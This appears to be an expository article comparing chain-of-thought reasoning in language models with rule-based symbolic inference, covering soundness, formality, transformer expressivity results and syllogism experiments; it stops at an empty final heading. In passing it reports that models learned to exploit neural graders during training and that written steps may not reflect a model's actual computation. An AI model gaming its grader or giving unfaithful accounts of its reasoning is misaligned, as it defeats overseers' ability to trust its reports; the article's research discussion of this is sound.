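# Which properties of symbolic reasoning are recovered by step-by-step reasoning in language models

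## Rule-based inference and step-by-step text

Symbolic reasoning derives conclusions from statements in a fixed notation by applying explicit rules. A symbolic reasoning program stores facts and rules, and it adds a new fact only when a rule permits it. Because the rules are few and fully stated, logicians can prove properties of the program before anyone runs it, for instance that it will never derive a false conclusion from true premises.

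A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, without giving it a list of inference rules. It can still write out intermediate steps before its answer. This text, called its chain of thought, often looks like a logician's derivation and often reaches the same conclusion. Researchers have therefore examined the properties that inference rules guarantee, one at a time, to see whether the written steps also have them.

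### A derivation by rules

Take three statements:

- Every wumpus is a yumpus.
- Every yumpus is slow.
- Sam is a wumpus.

ProntoQA, which Saparov and He (2022) introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, contains computer-generated logic problems, such as working out whether Sam is slow. The problems use nonsense nouns like "wumpus" so that a model can't answer from facts it saw in training, as it might if the question were about cats and mammals.

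ProntoQA problems need only two rules. The first, Axiom, allows any premise as a line of the derivation. The second, which Saparov and He call Hop, goes from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) to g(a). In words, if a is an f and every f is a g, then a is a g. Logicians usually split Hop into two smaller steps. Universal elimination goes from "every wumpus is a yumpus" to "if Sam is a wumpus, then Sam is a yumpus", and modus ponens goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

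| Line | Statement | In notation | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam is a wumpus | wumpus(Sam) | Axiom |
| 2 | Every wumpus is a yumpus | ∀x (wumpus(x) → yumpus(x)) | Axiom |
| 3 | Sam is a yumpus | yumpus(Sam) | Hop, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Every yumpus is slow | ∀x (yumpus(x) → slow(x)) | Axiom |
| 5 | Sam is slow | slow(Sam) | Hop, from 3 and 4 |

A program can find this derivation by forward chaining. It searches the "every" statements for one whose condition matches a stored fact, adds the conclusion to the stored facts, and repeats the search. The first pass yields line 3 and the second yields line 5. The third yields nothing new, so the program stops.

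Other programs apply the same rules backward, starting from the conclusion. Prolog, a programming language that grew out of work on logic in the early 1970s, treats a rule of the form "B if A₁, …, Aₙ" as an instruction to prove B by proving each of the A's. Barua (2026) traces the idea through that period in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*. To show that Sam is slow, Prolog would try to show that Sam is a yumpus, and then that Sam is a wumpus, which is a premise.

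### Properties that come with a proof

A sentence φ can follow from a set of premises Γ in two senses. Γ ⊢ φ means that the rules lead from Γ to φ in finitely many steps. Γ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in every situation in which every premise in Γ is true. The definitions alone don't guarantee that these relations agree, since the first is about manipulating symbols and only the second involves truth.

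Soundness, one half of the agreement between derivation and entailment, means that if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ. The wumpus rules are sound. A "situation" specifies the set of wumpuses, the set of yumpuses, and so on, and which thing is Sam. If Sam is in the first set, and everything in the first set is in the second, then Sam is in the second. Hop therefore preserves truth, and Axiom adds only premises, so a derivation of any length preserves truth too.

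That last inference depends on the list of rules being complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) ends its list with the clause "That's all folks", which means that a sentence is deducible only if it follows by those rules. Without that clause, checking every rule on the list would not justify the inference, because a derivation could use a rule that isn't on it.

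Completeness is the converse, that if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ. Axiom and Hop are not complete. "Every wumpus is slow" follows from the premises above, but the two rules cannot derive it because Hop only produces conclusions about a named individual. Saparov and He had to add a third rule to their checker to recognise steps that reach general conclusions like this one. The fuller system in the encyclopedia, which has rules for introducing and removing "and", "or", "if", "not", "every" and "some", is complete, a result that goes back to Kurt Gödel in 1930.

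Four more properties need only a brief introduction here.

*Formality* means that whether an inference is acceptable depends on its logical form, not its subject. Line 3 is just as acceptable if "cat" replaces "wumpus", "carnivore" replaces "yumpus" and "Fae" replaces "Sam". The same is true if "mammal" replaces "wumpus" and "cat" replaces "yumpus", even though the premise "every mammal is a cat" is false.

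*Compositionality* means that the meaning of an expression is determined by its parts and how they combine. Formal languages ensure this by allowing only one way to build each formula. English lacks this restriction, so a sentence like the encyclopedia's "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two readings.

*Monotonicity* means that extra premises never remove a conclusion. Line 5 still follows if we add the premise "Sam is asleep." It also follows if we add "Sam is not slow," although the premises then contradict each other and any statement follows from them in classical logic. Everyday reasoning often lacks this property, because new information can be a good reason to withdraw a conclusion. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a person told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws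 that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

*Transparency* means that the derivation is the computation itself. Lines 3 and 5 are steps the program carried out, so a reader who checks them is checking how the program actually reached its answer.

Rule-based systems, however, are brittle when knowledge is incomplete or expressed in ordinary language. A forward-chaining program cannot use an English paragraph about Sam until someone translates it into logical notation, and Barua notes that writing human knowledge in such notation by hand has long been difficult.

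### How a language model writes a chain of thought

A language model takes the English paragraph as it stands. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A small program picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. The cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

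For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is the product of the single choices:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The bar reads "given", and each factor depends on everything written so far. Suppose the wumpus problem is the prompt and the model has written "Sam is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a". The network might now give "yumpus" a probability of 0.97 and spread the other 0.03 over thousands of alternatives. (The figures are made up, and a real system would probably cut "yumpus" into several tokens.)

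A language model produces a direct answer and a chain of thought by the same procedure, and the two differ only in the text before the answer. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question whose answer is 1854. A direct response consists of the tokens for that number. A chain of thought might be "1856 minus 2 equals 1854", and separate software must then extract the answer from it.

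The extra text matters because a network does a fixed amount of work per token, running once through a set number of layers however hard the question is. Once the model has written "Sam is a yumpus", that sentence is part of the input, and the next conclusion is one hop away instead of two. Theorists have since worked out how much this intermediate text adds to what a network can compute.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

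In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) made the argument about fixed work per token and tested a remedy they called a scratchpad. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits with the schoolbook working written out, digit by digit, including each carry. On numbers of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved steadily with size, up to the largest tested, which had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. The method did not always help. After training on only 374 human-written Python programs, a model that wrote out the execution line by line got 5% of outputs right, compared with 10% for one that answered directly.

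Scratchpads could also help without special training. When Nye and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model got 20.1% of the polynomials right, against 8.8% when it answered directly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used only prompting, on a much wider range of problems. The prompt contained eight solved problems, each with its reasoning in plain English, followed by the new question, and the model continued in the same way. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. Small models gained nothing and wrote what Wei, Wang and colleagues called "fluent but illogical" chains.

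In one of the paper's control experiments, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots in place of reasoning. In another, the model gave its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy in both stayed about the same as with no chain. For those models, then, neither extra tokens alone nor merely including the reasoning somewhere in the response was enough to improve accuracy.

Researchers soon found that a bare instruction to think step by step could replace the solved examples, and the technique spread to all sorts of tasks. Sprague and colleagues reviewed 110 papers to see where it had helped. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. The benefit was therefore almost entirely limited to problems with a natural formal system, which a rule-based program could handle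 if someone translated them first. When Sprague and colleagues had models do only the translation and passed the result to a rule-based solver, the results were better than with a chain of thought. These figures come from models of 2024 or earlier.

The next change was in training. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning involves scoring a model's attempts and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for US high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI showed users a model-generated summary instead of the raw chain.

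OpenAI gave few details of the training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, set out a complete recipe. For each question the model under training, R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses. A simple program checked each final answer and gave a reward for correctness, plus one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Each response then received a score relative to its group:

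Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all have the right format, the correct ones score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the incorrect responses less likely. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the chains grew much longer, and passages that revisited earlier work, often beginning with "wait", became common.

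DeepSeek applied this reward "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". It also decided against using a second neural network to grade the steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders. A chain with a false step that reached the right answer by luck therefore received the same reward as a flawless one. If the steps became more reliable, it was because reliable steps lead to right answers more often.

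### The wumpus problem in prose

A current model, given the three statements about Sam, might write the following:

> Sam is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a yumpus, so Sam is a yumpus. Yumpuses are slow, so Sam is slow. The statement is true.

Every step is valid, and the two conclusions match lines 3 and 5 of the derivation, but the program and the language model produced their lines differently. The forward-chaining program added "Sam is a yumpus" because Hop applied to two earlier lines, and it could not have added "Sam is a zumpus". The language model wrote "yumpus" because that token was probable, and it could also have written "zumpus", which had a lower probability.

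Saparov and He give an example of step-by-step reasoning that failed. They asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, whether Alex, who is a zumpus, is hot. The model correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus" in four hops. One premise stated that no dumpus is hot, which would have answered the question. The model instead used another premise about dumpuses, which was valid but led away from the goal. A little later it wrote "Numpuses are jompuses", which no premise supported. It then went in a circle, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "True".

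Choosing more probable text would not have solved the problem. In another example, about whether Polly is angry, Saparov and He sampled the same question repeatedly and recorded the probability of each chain. One chain reached the right answer by valid steps, with an average probability of about 0.95 per token. Another relied on an invented premise, "Rompuses are not angry", and reached the wrong answer with an average of about 0.98. A false step can be highly probable because probability measures how well a continuation fits the patterns the network has learned.

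Ordinary chains of thought have no list of permitted steps, and therefore no way to reject a step that isn't permitted. Later refinements of the method have not supplied such a list. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that scratchpads keep intermediate results available but "do not explicitly constrain or validate transitions between states". Barua likewise holds that language models cannot guarantee logical correctness without an outside check.

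A system with no fixed list of rules can make bad inferences, but it can also make good ones that its designers left out. About 2.4% of InstructGPT's steps on the five-hop problems were of the "every wumpus is slow" kind, which are valid but which Axiom and Hop cannot produce. The model's prompt contained no such steps.

Transparency is in doubt for a separate reason, known as the problem of faithfulness: the written steps may not be what produces the answer. The network computes in its layers, and the text is its output. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as a window on the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

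### Four grades of recovery

"Do written steps restore this property?" has at least four possible answers, and much disagreement about machine reasoning comes from running them together.

| Grade | What it takes to establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed by construction | A proof that covers every input | Soundness of Axiom and Hop |
| Possible in principle | A proof that some setting of a network's parameters would have the property | Results on what networks can compute with written steps |
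| Achieved at a measured rate within a tested range | An experiment on named models, with stated tasks and lengths | 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps strictly valid on five-hop problems with invented words |
| Absent | A design with nothing to supply the property, or tests in which it fails | A closed list of rules in an ordinary chain of thought |

Most of what researchers know about language models comes from measuring how often they succeed on tests. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note that symbolic models can recombine known parts by construction, whereas a neural network has to show in tests that it can. They argue that language models now do about as well as people on the same tests, which is a strong claim but still one about success rates.

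A measured accuracy very close to 100% is not a guarantee. Saparov and He ran 400 problems in each condition. If a model had solved all 400, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.0075)⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That bound would apply only to problems like those in the test. For example, InstructGPT did well on one-hop and three-hop problems, but on five-hop problems its accuracy fell to chance when the premises came in the reverse of the order the proof needed. Most published tests used models older than those in use in December 2026, and a figure from 2022 is poor evidence of how reliable the newer models are.

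A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them. Proving that none exist is more informative, because then no amount of training will help that design.

The forward-chaining program is guaranteed to draw only conclusions that follow from its premises, but this doesn't ensure that the premises match the original text. If someone typed "every yumpus is slow" where the text had "most yumpuses are slow", the program will validly derive that Sam, a yumpus, is slow.

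## How much more a model can compute by writing steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads give every position a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. A small network then transforms each position's vector separately. All positions can go through a layer at the same time, but each layer must wait for the previous one to finish. The model therefore processes each token in a fixed number of consecutive stages, one per layer.

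This limit matters for long derivations. We could derive that Sam was slow because two "every" statements formed a path from wumpus to yumpus to slow. With a thousand such statements, the path might have several hundred links, and a model that followed one link per layer would not have enough layers. A model could instead join short paths into longer ones, doubling the length it covers with each layer, but a long enough path would still require too many layers. Theorists have asked whether any method could work for paths of every length, and how much written steps help.

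### What a model can compute without steps

Researchers usually study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits. A circuit passes input bits through a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of the bits it receives. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how much work has to happen in sequence.

TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. P is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomially many steps. It contains all of TC⁰, as well as tasks such as finding a path through a network or forward chaining with rules like "if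 A and B, then C".

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer answering without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The basic argument builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and joins these circuits together. The number of layers is constant, so the combined circuit's depth is too. The theorem assumes logarithmic precision, which means that the bits used for each number in the network grow in proportion to log n, about as many as it takes to store a position in a text of length n.

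Feng, Zhang and colleagues applied this limit to arithmetic in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), using remainders after division by a prime so that only finitely many numbers occur. They proved that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the width of the vectors, there is a problem length at which the model can't answer every arithmetic problem directly. They proved the same for systems of linear equations. Both proofs assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with log n.

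With written steps, a model with five layers and a fixed vector width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of any length. It rewrites the expression after each operation, so (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) becomes 5 × (4 − 1), then 5 × 3, then 15. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to "effective depth". The model feeds each written token back into its first layer, so later tokens build on results that have already passed through every layer.

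### How many steps add how much

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. Their yardstick was the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Despite its simplicity, it can run any algorithm. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that transformers can solve with t(n) written steps, then

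TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side means that if a Turing machine can decide a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can decide it in about t(n) written steps. The right side limits the gain, because a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's answer with memory proportional to t(n) + log n. It only has to store the chain and can recompute everything else. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a time limit with a different simulation, in which the machine also stores the vectors that attention uses from earlier tokens. It then needs only about n² + t(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

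| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems that transformers can solve | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax or averaging hard |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax |
| Proportional to n | All that a Turing machine solves in linear time, and none that need much more than quadratic time | Averaging hard |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Averaging hard |
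| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve | Averaging hard or softmax |

The first four rows assume logarithmic precision. Real language models use softmax attention, which gives every available position some weight, in proportion to the exponential of its score. Averaging hard attention is an idealisation that gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or divides it equally among positions that tie for the highest. For the left side of their formula, Merrill and Sabharwal also needed two small changes to the standard design, one in how layers rescale their inputs and one that stops a position from attending to itself. The right side holds with or without these changes.

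Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a model writing logarithmically many steps can solve only problems solvable in logarithmic memory, a class at least as large as TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter limit in the table, which comes from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Li, Liu and colleagues. A counting argument makes this limit plausible. Suppose each step is one of two tokens and n is 1,024. Ten steps allow only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can have a separate part for each chain, check them all at once, and use the one the model would write. With 1,024 steps, the number of possible chains has 309 digits, which is too many for this method.

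The row for P is the most relevant to symbolic reasoning. Forward chaining with "if A and B, then C" rules takes polynomial time, so some transformer can do it correctly on every input by writing out steps. No transformer can do this without steps unless TC⁰ equals P, because this kind of inference is among the hardest problems in P. Even with chains of polynomial length, no transformer can always decide what follows in full propositional logic, which allows free use of "and", "or" and "not", unless P = NP.

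### A Turing machine written out as text

To prove the left side of the formula, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how to build a transformer that imitates a given Turing machine, with one token per machine step. A Turing machine changes its tape as it goes, but a transformer can't alter text it has already written. Each token therefore records only what happened in one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The transformer never stores the tape itself.

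The network then reconstructs the part of the tape it needs. It adds up the earlier head movements to locate the current cell, finds the last step when the head was there, and takes the symbol written in that step. If the head has not been there before, the network takes the symbol from the input.

As a toy case, take a machine that accepts the input "ab" and nothing else. It begins in the state Start at cell 1 and has four rules:

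- In Start, on a: write x, move right, switch to Middle.
- In Middle, on b: write x, move left, switch to Check.
- In Check, on x: write x again, move right, stay in Check.
- In Check, on a blank cell: accept.

The machine rejects in every other case. The move left is unnecessary for this task, but it makes the machine return to cells it has changed.

| Step | Sum of earlier moves | Cell | Latest write there | Symbol read | Token written |
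|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | None | a, from the input | Middle, x, right |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | None | b, from the input | Check, x, left |
| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | Step 1 | x | Check, x, right |
| 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 2 | Step 2 | x | Check, x, right |
| 5 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | None | Blank | Accept |

At step 3, the first symbol in the prompt is still `a`. The state `Check` has no rule for `a`, so a model that relied on the prompt alone would reject. The token from step 1 supplies the correct symbol.

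An attention head can add up the moves, but it outputs their average instead of their sum. At step 5 the four earlier moves average 0.5, but the divisor changes from step to step, so the same cell can correspond to different averages. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with a layer-norm hash, which turns the average h/i and the fraction 1/i into the vector (h, 1, −h, −1), rescaled to length 1. The rescaling cancels the divisor i. Two such vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 otherwise, so hard attention can select the steps at the right cell. A second term in the score favours the latest of these steps.

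The differences between scores shrink quickly as h grows. For h = 1 and h = 2 the inner product is about 0.949, but for 100 and 101 it is about 0.999999995. Hard attention selects the larger score however small the difference. Softmax attention would give the two positions almost equal weight, and the 16-bit numbers common in practice can't represent the difference.

### Softmax attention and low precision

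A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited steps, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Whether this is true of transformers with softmax attention was an open question until *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can imitate a counter machine. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers instead of a tape, and its rules can only add fixed amounts to them and test whether they are zero or positive. With enough counters, it is as powerful as a Turing machine. The model can work out a counter's value by counting how often each token occurs, without having to find any particular earlier step. This suits softmax attention because attention computes averages, and a count is an average multiplied by a length.

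In one example, the model decides whether a string contains an even number of a's. At each step, it takes the number of a's and subtracts 2 for every "minus two" token written so far. If the result is positive, it writes another "minus two". If the result is zero, it accepts. If the result is negative, no rule applies and the model stops without accepting. A string with four a's gives 4, 2, 0 and is accepted, while one with three gives 3, 1, −1 and is not.

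Letter counts alone can't distinguish "ab" from "ba", so to handle arbitrary inputs, Jiang and colleagues added a term to the attention scores that depends on the relative positions of two tokens. The model first pads the text with dummy tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes the position of each letter in the input. This construction proves the theorem but has no practical use, because an input of 100 letters would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ dummy tokens.

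Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoided this slowdown by using larger transformers for longer computations, instead of one transformer for inputs of every length. The depth and width grow in proportion to the logarithm of the longest computation the transformer has to handle. The transformer represents positions in binary, with entries of −1, 0 and 1, so a match and a near miss get clearly different scores. The number of tokens is then proportional to the number of machine steps plus the length of the input. They calculate that the standard 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

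They also analysed summarized chains, in which the model from time to time writes out the machine's current tape, state and head positions, then continues from this summary alone. The amount of text it has to process at once then depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long it runs. This means much less text for a task like solving a Sudoku by trial and error, which can take millions of steps but only requires keeping track of one grid and a list of choices.

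### The shortest chain that works

A simulation shows that a certain number of steps is enough, but fewer might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves how long a chain has to be for four problems, assuming unique hard attention, in which each head takes information from a single position. In the table, N is the number of bits, digits or listed numbers.

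| Problem | Steps that every chain needs, up to a constant factor | Steps that suffice, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s in a bit string even? | N | N |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Finding the median of N numbers | N | N |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | Links × log(points) | Links × log(points) |

Their proof for parity supposes that a chain much shorter than the input can compute it. Fixing a small share of the input bits in the right way makes the attention heads focus on those bits, so that each written token depends on only a few of the remaining ones. Because the chain is short, it also depends on few of the remaining bits in total. Fixing those as well determines the whole chain and its answer but leaves most of the input free to vary. Flipping any one of the free bits changes the parity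 but not the chain's answer, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

A single head that can take in only one bit can still decide, without any steps, whether a string consists entirely of 1s, by attending to a 0 if there is one. Every bit matters for that task too, so a task can depend on every bit and still be solvable by such a head.

Amiri and colleagues also considered chains of meaningless dots, like those in the control experiment by Wei and colleagues. No polynomial-length chain of dots is enough for a transformer with unique hard attention to compute parity. In their experiments with small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, dots helped much less than real intermediate results, even when the dots far outnumbered the bits. The models still succeeded when the chain left out two of every three intermediate results, but not when it left out many more.

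These limits may not carry over to real models. Parity is in TC⁰, and some transformers with other kinds of attention can in principle compute it without writing any steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such a transformer could also learn to solve these problems with much shorter chains. But when they tested two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on parity and multiplication, the chains grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

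### Hidden vectors in place of text

A model can also repeat its computation without writing anything. A looped transformer feeds the vectors from its last layer back into its first, and other designs pass on a single vector in place of a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares these methods with written steps.

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, which can be done in three rounds of four, two and one. A written chain produces one result at a time, so it needs seven steps. A looped transformer with wide enough vectors can do all the additions in a round together, so it needs three rounds. In general, the number of written steps in Xu and Sato's construction grows with the size of a circuit, and the number of hidden rounds grows with its depth.

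This matters in Sam's case because a number of rounds proportional to log n is enough to find a path through any set of "every" statements, using the doubling method described above, whereas a model that writes the same number of steps stays within TC⁰. However, the vectors may have to grow polynomially with the input, the theorem allows a different model for each input length, and each round recomputes the whole sequence.

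Xu and Sato trained small models of both types. On arithmetic expressions, a looped transformer reached 99.4% accuracy with four rounds, while a model with 64 written steps reached 82.5%. On edit distance, the least editing needed to turn one string into another, eight rounds gave 90.7% and 64 written steps gave 94.8%. Hidden rounds were therefore more efficient, but not always more accurate.

Written steps have an advantage over reasoning in hidden vectors on problems where random choices help, because each sampled token is a random choice that later steps can build on. For example, a model can estimate how many combinations of truth values satisfy a formula by testing random combinations in writing and counting the ones that work. In Xu and Sato's definition, a model that reasons in hidden vectors makes no random choice until it outputs part of its answer. The proof that hidden reasoning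 can't match written steps in general assumes that some counting problems can be approximated efficiently only with randomness. The advantage disappears if the model writing the steps always picks the most probable token.

### From "can" to "does"

The positive theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that this doesn't mean a transformer can learn to use its steps effectively. The constructed transformers never write a wrong token. In a trained model, one error in the record of moves would put the head in the wrong cell from then on.

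Most of the negative results depend on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and P differ. If they were equal, a wide enough transformer could answer every problem in P without writing any steps, and polynomially many steps would add nothing in principle. Researchers widely believe that the classes differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. The question may be settled soon. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-produced results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October, though none of their titles mentions a separation of TC⁰ from P. In late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discussed new proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. He wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now seemed "not far", though such a proof would not by itself separate TC⁰ from P.

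The negative results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Feng and colleagues proved that direct answers must fail at some input length, but the theorem doesn't give that length for a model with a hundred layers. It could be longer than any problem users pose.

Written steps can help a model learn a task even when they aren't needed to make it possible. Some transformers can compute parity without steps, but in practice training on long strings fails unless the examples include intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's explanation that, because every bit affects the answer, only very precise parameter settings work, and training rarely finds them. Intermediate results make the problem much easier because each one depends on only a few tokens.

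To test whether their theorems predicted anything about training, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. A six-layer model with summaries learned this well. Without summaries, the same model did badly on long solutions, even though its training had included solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction suggests that more precise numbers would fix this, while Brösamle and Eckstein's suggests that a larger model would. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers solved the problem. A larger model with summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

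In all these training experiments, the researchers already knew an algorithm and gave the models examples of its steps. Feng and colleagues did the same for arithmetic and equations, where models learned to write correct solutions but mostly stayed below 60% accuracy when they had to answer directly. But nobody shows reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero which steps to write during training. The theorems guarantee that every problem in P has a correct procedure the model could use, but not that this kind of training will find it.

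## Whether inference follows form rather than content

A model that had learned forward chaining would also have its formality, and would handle cats and wumpuses alike. We can define this property exactly in terms of replacing words. Let σ be a replacement that changes the non-logical words in the same way throughout and leaves logical words such as "every", "some", "not" and "if" as they are. A valid argument then stays valid:

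If Γ ⊨ φ, then σ(Γ) ⊨ σ(φ)

Rules like Hop depend only on form by construction. In Hop, f, g and a are only placeholders, so replacing the words in every line of a derivation produces another correct derivation.

A substitution may replace two different words with the same word. This preserves validity, but it can also make an invalid argument valid. For example, replacing "mammal" with "cat" turns "Every cat is a mammal, so every mammal is a cat" into "Every cat is a cat, so every cat is a cat", which is trivially valid. A fair test of formality therefore gives different words different replacements.

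Most tests use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms by "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". The examples below come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025). A conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
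| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The two valid arguments have the same form: all B are A, all B are C, so some C are A. This form is valid only if at least one B exists, which traditional logic assumes and modern logic does not.

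People often fail to judge arguments by form alone. Evans, Barston and Pollard found in 1983 that people tend to accept invalid syllogisms with plausible conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues that found similar biases in language models, both on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check an "if" rule. Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge interferes with judgments of validity in both people and models. A forward-chaining program doesn't have this problem, because it applies its rules by form alone.

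### How much written steps reduce the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premises. They filled in each pair with ten sets of related nouns, such as labradors, dogs and canines, in a plausible and an implausible version. Only 27 of the 64 pairs have a valid conclusion. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Google's Gemma 3 family. Each model judged the arguments once by answering only "valid" or "invalid", and once after being told to think step by step.

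The content effect measures how much more accurate a model is when plausibility points to the right answer. If A is the accuracy on a group of syllogisms, then

CE = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

A value of 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answers, and 0 means that it makes no difference on average. Qwen2.5-32B had these results:

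| Syllogisms | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 |

For direct answers, the two gaps average 34.8 points (39.1 and 30.5). In Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, steps reduced the content effect from 0.213 to 0.014 (or 0.017 in the paper's results for all ten models). Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without steps and from −0.006 to 0.147 with them. Only Qwen3-32B didn't improve, going from 0.063 to 0.064. Steps made it more accurate overall, but slightly less accurate on valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

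A content effect of zero does not show that a model follows form. With written steps, Gemma3-12B had a content effect of −0.006 but still got about 10% of the invalid syllogisms wrong. It may have applied a wrong rule regardless of the nouns, which would still be formal, or its mistakes may have depended on the nouns in ways that cancel out in the average. Following form also isn't enough for good reasoning, since a program that always answers "valid" is perfectly formal.

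### A competition on syllogisms

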